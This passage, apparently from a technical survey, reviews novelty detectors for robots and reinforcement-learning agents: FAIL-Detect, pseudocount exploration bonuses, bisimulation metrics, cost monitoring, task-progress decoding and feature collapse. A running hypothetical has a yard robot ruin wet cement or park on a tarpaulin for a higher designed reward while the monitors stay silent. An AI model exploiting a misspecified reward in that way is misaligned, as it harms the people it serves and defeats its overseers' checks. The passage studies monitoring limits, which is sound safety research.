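The detector also flags familiar places seen from unfamiliar angles. In one test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and counted an alarm as correct only when the agent interacted with the disabled goal. Accuracy was 0.49, because the most common first alarm came from a view through the open door that the agent had never had reason to look at during training. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. Training the world model on more views removed these false alarms, but it required knowing in advance which harmless views to include.

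The same approach works on robots when an object moves unexpectedly. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) describes a detector that compares observed latent states with imagined ones, using a separate threshold for each task. The detector flags a displaced block, which the robot then has to find again.

### FAIL-Detect

Telling useful alarms from needless ones requires recording whether the agent failed. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) with FAIL-Detect, a system for robots that learn by imitating people. They trained its detectors only on successful runs and compared nine scores.

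| Kind of score | Names | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Density | lopO, logpZO | An unlikely observation |
| Second-order uncertainty | NatPN, DER | Uncertainty about a predicted distribution |
| One-class | RND, CFM | A failed imitation of a random network, or a curved path from observation to noise |
| Computed without further training | SPARC, STAC, PCA-kmeans | Jerky actions, inconsistent plans, or distance from clusters of training features |

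Their new score, logpZO, uses a network $f_\theta$ that learns to move observations towards Gaussian noise. For an observation $O$, it estimates the matching noise in one step and takes its squared length:

$$Z_O = O + f_\theta(O, 0), \qquad s(O) = \lVert Z_O \rVert^2$$

The method used by Xu and colleagues should map familiar observations to values that are common in Gaussian noise, and strange ones to values further out. Each observation combines camera features with the robot's joint readings. The image encoders were ResNet or CLIP networks, but Xu and colleagues trained them further with the robot's policy, so the results do not show how well general-purpose features work on their own.

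The threshold changes during a run, because a score that is normal while reaching for a towel may be abnormal while folding it. Xu and colleagues computed the average score of successful runs at each moment and added a margin wide enough that about 95% of new successful runs should stay below the threshold throughout. Like the simpler threshold recipe, this technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees the rate only for new runs that resemble the familiar ones.

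The simulated tasks were placing a nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. In some runs, the experimenters shifted a camera by 10 cm partway through. On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a red towel and cleaning up a spill. In the new conditions, the red towel was crumpled and had a blue spatula beside it, and the cleaning towel was green, while training had included only white and grey ones. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly, averaged about 76% for the best score in simulation and 74% for the best score on the real robot. The most reliable scores were logpZO and random network distillation.

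Thresholds set on familiar runs worked well in simulation, even after the camera moved. On the real robot, with new starting conditions, most scores did worse, and they sometimes marked most runs as failures and recognized almost no successes. With the green towel, one policy still cleaned up the spill in 38 of 50 runs (76%), so a detector that flagged every run would have been wrong about those 38.

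Xu and colleagues suspect that many of these alarms were partly justified, since successful runs in new conditions were often slow or jerky. But the guarantee had also lost its basis. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that conformal guarantees do not automatically hold when deployment conditions change. Xu and colleagues also tried setting thresholds from successful runs in each new condition, which helped. This works for an expected change, such as a green towel, but a robot facing an unforeseen change has no successful runs from which to set a threshold.

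### Two rewards, one alarm

General-purpose features reduce false alarms when the encoder's training happened to remove the harmless change. If an encoder has learned to represent a scene the same way in daylight and at dusk, a novelty detector using its features won't flag sunset as novel, even if the robot trained only at noon. The features still contain everything else that the encoder's training preserved, whether or not it matters to this agent.

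The choice of what to ignore can be wrong for the task. *Mask World Model* (2026) evaluates robots after changes to the tablecloth, the lighting and the colour of the objects they handle, and treats all three as nuisances. That is reasonable for a robot that stacks blocks of any colour, but not for one that sorts them by colour.

Suppose two robots train in the same laundry, use the same frozen encoder and record the same observations. One must move every towel to a shelf, while the other must keep coloured towels out of a bleach wash. Both have handled only white towels. When a green towel arrives, both robots get the same features, the same distances to the training data and therefore the same novelty score. With the same threshold, either both robots stop or neither does, so one of them is wrong however good the encoder is.

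A system can judge relevance separately, after the detector raises an alarm. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes anomalies to a vision-language model, which reduced false alarms from harmless events such as a person walking past in the background. This filter can dismiss a needless alarm about the green towel, but if the encoder has discarded colour, the towel's colour triggers no alarm for the filter to check.

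## Measuring novelty in features trained on the task or the reward

The two laundry robots received the same alarm because their encoder had learned nothing about either job. A detector trained on the task might ignore whatever is irrelevant to it. Researchers have built such detectors from the features an agent uses to estimate value, a distance defined by future reward, the costs an agent incurs, and its progress on a task. Each method determines what is relevant from the designed reward or from task data, so wet cement is a hard test for all of them.

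### Value features

The argument for value features comes from research on exploration, where an agent earns a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, describes how one such bonus failed in Q\*bert, a game where the player must jump on every cube. The second level has new colours but the same goal and structure. The bonus used features from an autoencoder, which made the whole level look new, and the agent scored lower than one that explored with random moves.

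Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017) argue in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* that two states should count as similar only if they share the features that determine a state's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Their agent estimates value as a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top \varphi(s)$, and measures novelty using the same features.

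Suppose there are $M$ features, each either 0 or 1. Let $N_t(\varphi_i)$ be the number of the $t$ steps so far on which feature $i$ had its present value. The method treats the features as independent and gives the state the density

$$\rho_t(\varphi) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} \frac{N_t(\varphi_i) + \tfrac12}{t+1}$$

Let $\rho'_t$ be the density that the state would have after one more visit. The pseudocount estimates how often the agent has, in effect, already been there, and the bonus shrinks as it grows:

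$$\hat N = \frac{\rho_t\,(1-\rho'_t)}{\rho'_t-\rho_t}, \qquad \text{bonus} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\hat N}}$$

In an example from Martin and colleagues, the agent has seen the features (0, 1, 0) three times and nothing else. Applying the formulas with their usual setting, $\beta = 0.05$, gives these values.

| Features | Density | Density after a visit | Pseudocount | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 | 0.03 |
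| (1, 1, 0) | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The familiar state's pseudocount is close to three, the number of times the agent has visited it. The agent has never seen the other two states, but the one that shares two features with states the agent has visited gets a smaller bonus than the one that shares none.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with this bonus averaged 2,745 points, compared with 400 for an agent that had the same features and learning algorithm but explored at random. On Venture, the scores were 1,169 and 0. The bonus beat random exploration on both games, but this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using value features. Another agent, which computed pseudocounts from the raw game state, scored 3,459 on Montezuma's Revenge.

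The bonus failed on Freeway, where the agent has to cross a busy road. The agent scored zero, against 29.9 with random exploration, because it stood still and collected bonuses for new patterns of traffic. A smaller $\beta$ solved the problem. Martin and colleagues blame the many features in Freeway that don't help to find the best policy. They had argued that features used to estimate value must be relevant to it, or the estimate would be poor. But an estimate can be good with irrelevant features present, as long as the relevant ones are there too, because the irrelevant ones can have weights near zero. The pseudocount doesn't use the weights $\theta$, so irrelevant features still affect the bonus.

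The method could serve as a safety detector by raising an alarm when the pseudocount is low, but some errors that hardly matter in exploration are serious in an alarm. Suppose a mowing robot has spent half its training near people with the blade off and half away from people with the blade on. Each feature has taken each value half the time, so the method assigns a density of 1/4 to all four combinations, including a running blade near a person, even though this never happened in training. An alarm that overlooks this combination may fail to prevent an injury, while an explorer would only miss one thing to learn.

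Exploration also corrects itself, but this depends on the reward being right. An agent drawn into a bad state gets a low reward and lowers its estimate of that state's value. But the yard robot gets no penalty on wet cement, and if it keeps counting visits after training, each crossing makes cement more familiar.

If the robot's value features are just distance and blueness, the detector also misses wet cement on the first crossing, because no score computed from those two features can detect it. A surplus feature for the texture of the ground could reveal the wet cement, since the pseudocount treats all features alike. The kind of feature that kept the Freeway agent at the roadside could therefore also keep the robot off the wet cement.

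### Bisimulation

Bisimulation takes the choice of relevant features away from the designer and derives it from the reward function. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a \Big[(1-\kappa)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big| + \kappa\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\,P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\,d\big)\Big]$$

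The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later differences. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of next states, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. That distance is measured with $d$ itself, so the definition of $d$ is recursive.

Suppose the yard robot is waiting 2 metres from the platform, either in daylight or at dusk. The designed reward is −2 in both states, and at each step the light changes with probability 0.1. Call the distance between the two states $x$. From daylight the next state is daylight with probability 0.9, and from dusk it is daylight with probability 0.1, so 0.8 of the probability must move a distance $x$. Then

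$$x = (1-\kappa)\cdot 0 + \kappa\cdot 0.8x$$

The only solution is $x = 0$. Every pixel may differ, but the background has dropped out.

If the camera had no brightness correction and dusk changed the designed reward by 1, the equation with $\kappa = 0.9$ would become $x = 0.1 + 0.72x$. The distance would rise to about 0.36 because the designed reward would now depend on light.

The distance between wet and dry cement is zero if the robot rolls over both in the same way, because the designed reward is the same for both. If the reward instead subtracted 20 points for driving onto wet cement, the distance would be at least $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. Cement that trapped the robot short of the platform would also make the distance positive under the designed reward, but that distance would reflect the robot's failure to park, not the damage to the cement.

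Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an image encoder to approximate such a metric. It turns two observations into codes $z_i$ and $z_j$, and training minimizes

$$J = \Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i-r_j| - \gamma\,W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards received, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $\hat P_i$ and $\hat P_j$ are a learned model's Gaussian predictions of the next codes. $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians. The loss is zero when the distance between the codes equals the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the two predictions.

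To test the encoder, they replaced the backgrounds of simulated control tasks with moving distractors and natural videos. In a highway-driving simulator, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. They reported that agents with this encoder coped with distractions substantially better than agents whose encoders learned by reconstructing or contrasting images. These experiments measured how well the agents acted and did not test how a novelty detector would respond to a new background.

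That difference matters because the loss only compares pairs of observations from the agent's own experience. An encoder learns to ignore videos if it has seen many different ones with the same rewards. If the yard robot trained only at noon, nothing in training required its encoder to give noon and dusk the same code, and a detector on those codes might still flag every sunset. The result for wet cement is equally unpredictable if cement was absent from training. Wet and dry cement are identical under the exact metric, but the encoder might give the wet patch an odd code by accident.

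The laundry robots have the same problem. The designed reward for the robot that guards the bleach wash may penalize coloured towels heavily, but if the robot has handled only white towels, no pair in its data links a difference in colour to a difference in reward. Training on this data is therefore no more likely to make its encoder keep colour than the shelving robot's training is, even if its reward function depends on colour.

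The loss also covers only the actions that the policy took, whereas the exact metric covers every action. For example, if a robot never reverses, a difference that would show up only in reverse cannot affect its codes.

Later papers revised the metric. *MICo* (2021) argues that deep bisimulation methods need extra assumptions, such as Gaussian transitions, to learn the metric correctly, and proposes a similarity measure that doesn't need them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, find two further faults. The usual definition of the reward difference is imprecise, so the metric cannot represent some distinct situations, and the balance between present and later differences is fixed, although the best balance varies with the task and the stage of training. They report that a revised metric with adaptive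 weights performs well on DeepMind Control and Meta-World, two standard sets of simulated tasks. Neither revision would distinguish wet cement from dry if the designed reward and its consequences were the same for both.

### Monitoring cost

A detector can also measure the robot's performance instead of its observations. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, assign each run a cost between 0 and 1. They count a new setting as novel only if the policy's expected cost there is higher than in training, so a change that does not affect the cost does not count as novel.

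The detector needs an upper limit on the cost to expect in familiar conditions. The average over the training runs may be too optimistic, because training chose the policy to do well on them. PAC-Bayes theory supplies a safer limit. The designer starts with a distribution $P_0$ over policies, training on $m$ environments changes it to $P$, and the robot draws one policy $\pi$ from $P$ and keeps it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's expected cost in training conditions is no higher than

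$$\bar C = \hat C(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P \,\Vert\, P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}$$

where $\hat C(\pi)$ is the average cost on the $m$ environments and the divergence $D_2$ grows as training moves $P$ away from $P_0$. With 10,000 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is at least 0.033.

The robot then runs in $n$ new environments and records an average cost $C'$. If $C'$ is above $\bar C$ and the bound holds, the probability of so high an average in a setting no costlier than training is at most

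$$\exp\big(-2n\,(C'-\bar C)^2\big)$$

The detector raises an alarm when this value is 0.05 or lower. With $\bar C = 0.1$, three failures in four attempts give an average cost of 0.75 and a value of 0.034, which triggers the alarm. A second version of the detector puts a confidence interval around the difference in cost. It lets the user set the maximum rate of false alarms, and it can classify a setting as familiar or return "unknown".

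Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a cost of 0 for a successful lift and 1 for a failure, and obtained a bound of 0.1. (The formula above cannot give a bound below 0.14 for 500 mugs, but they derive it from a stronger inequality that can.) When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detectors raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. The detectors did not flag new mugs.

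Unlike most of the tests of raw and general-purpose features, the drone experiment included a harmless change. The drone used a depth image to choose manoeuvres, and its cost rose as it came closer to obstacles. In one altered setting, with four randomly placed obstacles, the expected cost was almost the same as in training. Two detectors based on the policy network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test batches from this setting, while the cost monitor flagged 0.1%.

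It also detected wind from a fan in a test on a real drone. Its confidence rose with the fan's speed and reached the alarm level at full power, about 5 metres per second. The depth image did not show the wind, so no detector that used only the policy's outputs could have caught it. A cost monitor can therefore detect a change that is missing from the representation of the scene, provided the change affects the cost.

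Small samples make the monitor slow to react to moderate harm. With ten runs, the average cost must exceed the bound by about 0.39 before the first version raises an alarm. When Farid and colleagues narrowed the gaps between the obstacles for the real drone, ten flights gave a confidence of 81%, short of the required 95%. The guarantee also applies only to a batch of fixed size. Farid and colleagues leave for future work a robot that meets environments one after another, and a detector that uses predicted costs so that the robot would not have to fail first.

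For the yard robot, the natural cost is the shortfall in designed reward. A trip through wet cement ends on the platform and earns the usual 5 points, so the monitor will not raise an alarm however many slabs the robot ruins. The blue tarpaulin is a worse case, because parking there raises the designed reward from 5 to 8. This lowers the cost, and a setting with a lower cost counts as familiar.

The monitor would work if someone inspected the yard after each trip and recorded a cost of 1 for tracks in cement. With a bound of 0.1, one ruined slab gives a value of 0.20 and two give 0.04, so the alarm would go off after the second. But an inspector who knows to look for tracks could report the first ruined slab.

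### Task progress

Some robots' internal features track how far along a task is, which might reveal trouble before the outcome is known. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images, joint readings and a written instruction into movements. Their version had learned ten simulated tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, from 500 demonstrations each.

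They defined progress as the share of time remaining, $1 - t/T$ at step $t$ of a demonstration that lasts $T$ steps, and trained a linear function of the model's internal features $z_t$ to predict it. The detector compares this prediction with a schedule based on the task's usual duration $\bar T$:

$$V(t) = \big(w^\top z_t + b\big) - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\bar T}\Big)$$

If a task usually takes 100 steps, 40% of the time should remain at step 60. A prediction that 70% remains gives $V = 0.3$, a sign that the robot has fallen behind. The alarm sounds when $V$ exceeds a threshold.

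For the test, Bhardwaj and colleagues altered the camera images partway through a run and counted every altered run as novel. The table gives the AUROC for single planning steps and for whole episodes judged by their highest score.

| Alteration | Single steps | Whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Noise | 0.938 | 0.963 |
| Black patches | 0.802 | 0.948 |
| Colour shift | 0.750 | 0.950 |

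The progress detector was trained without any altered images and scored 0.871 and 0.960 over all four alterations. The best competing method, which was trained on labelled examples of two alterations, scored 0.844 and 0.894 on the other two.

These labels do not separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain the weaker single-step results by noting that the robot can often still see enough under a colour shift or black patches to act plausibly and advance. A detector of reward-relevant shifts should not flag such steps, but the test counts each one it leaves unflagged as an error. The 0.750 for colour may therefore understate how useful the detector would be to a robot whose task does not depend on colour.

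The results for whole episodes may overstate the method's performance for another reason. The schedule keeps falling over time, so $V$ would rise during any long episode even if the predicted progress never changed. A plain timer might therefore detect many of the altered runs, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare their method with one. They acknowledge that their definition of progress mixes elapsed time with real completion of the task.

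Normal progress also doesn't show that the robot is doing the right task. When the experimenters changed the fruit named in the instruction, the predicted progress barely changed. In all ten runs of a separate test, the robot ignored the changed word and reached for the original fruit. A detector using this prediction could therefore raise no alarm while the robot made normal progress toward the wrong fruit. The experimenters also trained a second predictor on swapped instructions. It did respond to the change, but it explained only 33% of the variation in ordinary progress, compared with 95% for the first predictor, which the detector used.

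Suppose a similar detector monitors the yard robot, whose trips usually take 20 seconds. If the robot drives straight through wet cement at its normal speed, its progress matches the schedule and $V$ stays near zero. If it takes the detour, the trip lasts 30 seconds, so a third of it remains at the scheduled end. Even with a perfect prediction of progress, $V$ reaches 0.33, and a threshold of 0.3 would flag the robot for avoiding the cement.

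## What task training discards

Most of the detectors trained on the task missed wet cement, each for a different reason. A more general explanation would be that training a network for a task removes from its features whatever the task does not require. Information theory gives a precise way to state this idea, and in December 2025 a group of researchers used it to prove a theorem about what image classifiers lose. The theorem covers less than it seems to, but the group's experiments do show a loss.

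### Sufficient representations and the information bottleneck

The entropy $H(a)$ of a quantity $a$ is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a quantity that never varies has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another:

$$I(a;b) = H(a) - H(a \mid b)$$

It is zero when the two are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy of either one.

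Suppose a network receives an input $x$, computes a representation $z$ and must predict $y$. The representation is sufficient if someone who knows $z$ would learn nothing more about $y$ from the input, which means that $I(x;y \mid z) = 0$. The raw image is always sufficient. A minimal sufficient representation is a function of every other sufficient one, so it keeps only what all of them must keep. According to the information bottleneck, a theory of idealized supervised learning, training approaches such a representation by minimizing

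$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term is the cost of keeping information about the input, and $\beta$ sets the value of information about the answer.

For example, a classifier for the yard robot might have to tell paving from grass. Suppose the two are equally common, the sky is clear half the time over each, and the images differ in no other way. With $\beta = 2$, the possible representations compare as follows.

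| What $z$ keeps | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;y)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and sky | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ground | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sky | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the ground alone gives the lowest loss. Information about the sky costs one bit and does nothing for the prediction.

### Domain feature collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply this reasoning to classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite pictures. They divide the input into class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the domain. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help a detector to reject a holiday photograph, but it does not help a classifier to choose between diseases. The theorem is that any sufficient representation that minimizes $\mathcal{L}$ has

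$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

The proof compares all the sufficient representations. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, so $I(x;z)$ equals $H(z)$. Every sufficient $z$ also has the same $I(z;y)$, namely $I(x;y)$, which leaves $H(z)$ as the only part of the loss that can differ. The lowest possible value of $H(z)$ is $I(x;y)$, and a representation that consists of the label alone reaches it. Now split the entropy in two:

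$$H(z) = I(z;x_y) + H(z \mid x_y)$$

The first part is at least $I(x;y)$, because the class features determine the label. If $z$ carries any information about $x_d$, which is independent of $x_y$, then $z$ can't be a function of $x_y$ alone. The second part is therefore above zero, so $H(z)$ exceeds its minimum.

The argument requires that domain and class features are independent, that the class features determine the label, that all training images share one domain, and that training compresses fully without losing information about the label. The features are not independent if, say, a hospital photographs one type of tissue with a different microscope, because the microscope then helps predict the class. Yang and colleagues concede that full compression may not occur in practice.

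### What the theorem settles about an unseen value

The mutual information in the theorem is an average over the distribution of training images. If the yard robot trained only on dry ground, the wetness of the ground never varied, so its entropy was zero. The mutual information between wetness and $z$ is then zero for every encoder, including one that outputs the raw image. The equation in the theorem therefore holds both for encoders that would reveal wet cement perfectly and for encoders that would hide it.

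One encoder for the paving-and-grass task outputs 0 for grass and 1 for any hard surface, wet or dry. Another does the same, except that it outputs 2 for wet cement. They agree on every training image, so they have the same loss and both satisfy the theorem, but only the second raises an alarm on wet cement.

Yang and colleagues exclude variables with zero entropy from their proofs, so the theorem applies only to domain features that vary within the domain, such as the graininess of X-rays. It implies that a fully compressed representation retains no information about the variation in graininess in the training data, but it does not determine the output for a degree of graininess absent from that data.

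A prediction about unseen values needs a further assumption about how training treats weights that the data never use. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of a network's weights, provides one. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, work through a linear example in which the input is $x = y\,a + s$. Here $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the two classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to them. The representation is $z = Ax$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty and doesn't improve the prediction, so the best $A$ has none. For a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, the change in the representation is

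$$A\delta = 0$$

even if no training image ever varied in the direction of $\delta$. Weight decay therefore removes the leftover random weights that let a linear version of random network distillation detect novelty. If wetness is perpendicular to the difference between paving and grass, a linear classifier trained this way cannot register it. A deep network need not behave like a linear one, so this part of the question is empirical.

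### Eleven narrow datasets

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on 11 datasets that each cover one domain: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rubbish, diseased leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. They withheld a third of the classes from each dataset and repeated this with five different selections. A detector had to recognize images from the withheld classes and images from other domains, such as handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

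They compared a frozen DINOv2 network with networks fine-tuned on each dataset. The table gives FPR@95 by OpenOOD's convention, which is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as novel when 95% of novel images are detected. The averages leave out the rocks.

| Score | Features | Withheld classes | Foreign domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | DINOv2, frozen | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | DINOv2, fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |
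| Softmax confidence | ResNet, fine-tuned | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | ResNet, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | ResNet, fine-tuned | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Filter, then nearest neighbour | Frozen DINOv2, then fine-tuned ResNet | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The first two rows use the same network design and score and differ only in fine-tuning, so they are the clearest evidence that task training discards something. Fine-tuning on the classes made unfamiliar classes somewhat easier to detect and foreign domains much harder. On satellite images, softmax confidence (the ResNet's confidence in its top answer) did worse on pictures from foreign domains, at 49.8%, than on unfamiliar kinds of land use, at 41.3%.

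The loss was only partial, though. A detector with no information would have an FPR@95 of 95%. The Mahalanobis score did much better than softmax confidence on the same ResNet, so the features held information about the domain that the confidence score did not reflect.

The paper's abstract reports an FPR@95 of 53% for detecting MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the paper's tables, 53.0% is the average over all eight foreign sets for softmax confidence on the colon data, and the figure for MNIST alone is 38.2%. The figures for individual sets range from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures. Softmax confidence therefore detected the chest X-rays, the other medical images, most easily, but the ReAct score had an FPR@95 of 41.0% on them with the same network.

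Yang and colleagues say that they did not measure the mutual information directly. They infer a lower bound on it from detection performance, using a result called Fano's inequality. If a test contains equal numbers of familiar and foreign images and $z$ holds $I$ bits about which is which, a detector's error rate $e$ must satisfy

$$H_b(e) \ge 1 - I$$

where $H_b(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. With 0.1 bits, no detector can be wrong less than about 32% of the time. Good detection therefore proves that a representation contains the information. Poor detection proves much less, since the score may simply use the information badly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The information in this inequality is also an average over familiar and foreign images together, so it is a different quantity from the one in the theorem.

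Their remedy is to run a filter before the ordinary detector. The filter measures the distance from each image to its fiftieth-nearest training image in frozen DINOv2 features and rejects the image if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for training images. Images that pass go to the ordinary detector, which uses the fine-tuned features. When that detector used nearest neighbours, adding the filter lowered the error on foreign domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the error on withheld classes almost unchanged.

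The filter did badly on rocks, where the combined detector still had an error of 52.5%. Odd training photographs, such as one of a marble countertop, pushed the threshold so high that many foreign images passed. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced the error to 27.9%. The filter also depends on what information DINOv2 keeps. Almost all the foreign images differed from the training images in many ways. Wet cement in a familiar yard differs in only one way, which makes it more like the withheld classes, where frozen DINOv2 did worst.

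### Neural collapse

This loss of information can also be described geometrically. Classifiers trained well past zero training error often show neural collapse, which Liu and Qin (2023) summarize in four properties in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. The features of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible, so with $C$ classes the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean. Classification then amounts to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

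Three collapsed classes form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane. In general, $C$ collapsed classes occupy only $C-1$ dimensions. Yang and colleagues checked this in their 2026 paper by computing the effective rank of a network's features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary noticeably. A ResNet with 2,048 features, trained on six classes of colon tissue, had an effective rank of 5.2.

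Collapse can make novel inputs easier to detect as well as harder. Suppose a network places grass at −1 and paving at +1 on a single axis, with a spread of 0.05 around each. Gravel, which was not in the training data, lands at 0.2. That is 16 spreads from paving, so the tight clusters make gravel easy to detect. Wet cement lands at 1.02, where the detector can't distinguish it from paving.

Several papers find the helpful side. Liu and Qin built a detector that measures how closely an image's features $h$ align with the weights $w_c$ of the predicted class, and adds a term for the size of the features:

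$$\cos(w_c,\, h-\mu)\,\lVert w_c\rVert + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training feature, $\alpha$ is a constant, and a low value indicates novelty. On a network partway through training on CIFAR-10, the score detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.913 for softmax confidence. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares the layers of one network trained on 100 ImageNet categories. Layers with stronger collapse detected novelty better (correlation 0.77) but were less useful for learning new categories (correlation −0.60). Layers differ in more than their degree of collapse, so the correlations alone don't show that collapse was the cause. Harun and colleagues then trained networks that resist collapse in the earlier layers and enforce it near the output, and report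 gains in both detecting novelty and learning new categories. *BootOOD* (2025) also builds a detector around the structure that collapse produces.

By contrast, *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes detectors' failure to detect simple geometric structures to the compression that accompanies collapse. Differences in training data may explain much of the disagreement. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain animals, vehicles and many kinds of scene, so a network needs varied features to separate their classes. On Yang and colleagues' narrow datasets, Liu and Qin's detector had an error of 36.1% on foreign domains, close to that of softmax confidence and more than twice that of the Mahalanobis score. A reward model trained in one yard also learns from narrow data.

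The features also collapse to different degrees on different datasets. In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues found severe collapse on six of eight datasets and mild collapse on rocks and rubbish. They attribute the mild collapse to the variety of images within each class. But rocks and rubbish were also among the three smallest training sets, so the milder collapse may partly reflect shorter training. With 300 passes through the data and 256 images per update, the network made about 1,500 updates on the rocks and 127,000 on kidney tissue.

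### Teacher-guided training

The filter keeps a second network running alongside the first. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues instead try to stop the classifier from losing the information while it trains. A frozen DINOv2 network acts as a teacher. For each training image, they take the teacher's features $u(x)$, subtract their average $\mu$, and remove the directions in which the class averages differ:

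$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (u(x)-\mu) - P_{\text{cls}}\,(u(x)-\mu)$$

where $P_{\text{cls}}$ is the projection onto those directions. What remains describes how images vary within a class. The classifier must predict this remainder from its own features $z$, through an extra output stage $h$, while it also learns the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big)$$

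They set $\lambda$ to 1 in the main experiments and discard the teacher and the extra stage after training, so running the detector takes no more compute than before. The table gives FPR@95 averaged over eight narrow datasets, with the same convention as above.

| Detector | Withheld classes | Foreign domains |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Mahalanobis | 70.1% | 25.6% |
| The same with a teacher | 59.1% | 13.9% |
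| ResNet, ViM | 70.1% | 26.4% |
| The same with a teacher | 60.7% | 15.7% |
| Teacher alone, Mahalanobis | 81.2% | 1.1% |

The method improved both kinds of detection, although it still fell far short of the teacher on foreign domains. Average classification accuracy also rose, but accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 points. When the classifier was a DINOv2 network, the Mahalanobis error on foreign domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the teacher had the same design as the classifier.

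The teacher's remainder mixes variation that matters for reward with variation that doesn't, which is a problem for a detector of reward-relevant shifts. Light and ground texture both vary within the paving class, so a classifier that learns to predict the remainder may become more sensitive to dusk as well as to wet cement. Every novel image in these tests came from a withheld class or a different domain, and the tests included no harmless changes.

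### From class labels to a reward model

The information-theoretic argument holds for any $y$ that the input determines, so it still applies when a reward replaces the class label. If $y$ is the designed reward, the reward alone is by definition a sufficient and minimal representation. This is worse than losing only the unmentioned features, because it also merges mentioned features and spurious correlates into one number. Suppose the blue tarpaulin lies 4.9 metres from the yard robot's platform. Parking on it earns a designed reward of 10 − 4.9 = 5.1, slightly more than the platform's 5, while the intended reward is −4.9. A detector given the pair $(b, d)$ would detect that the camera frame is twice as blue as it ever was in training, whereas a detector given only the reward would have to distinguish 5.1 from 5.

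Networks that predict numbers compress their features in this way. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict robot actions, driving speed and steering, and people's ages. When a network predicted $n$ numbers, its last-layer features collapsed towards an $n$-dimensional space (a line when $n = 1$). The collapse did not occur without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that the effect extends to earlier layers.

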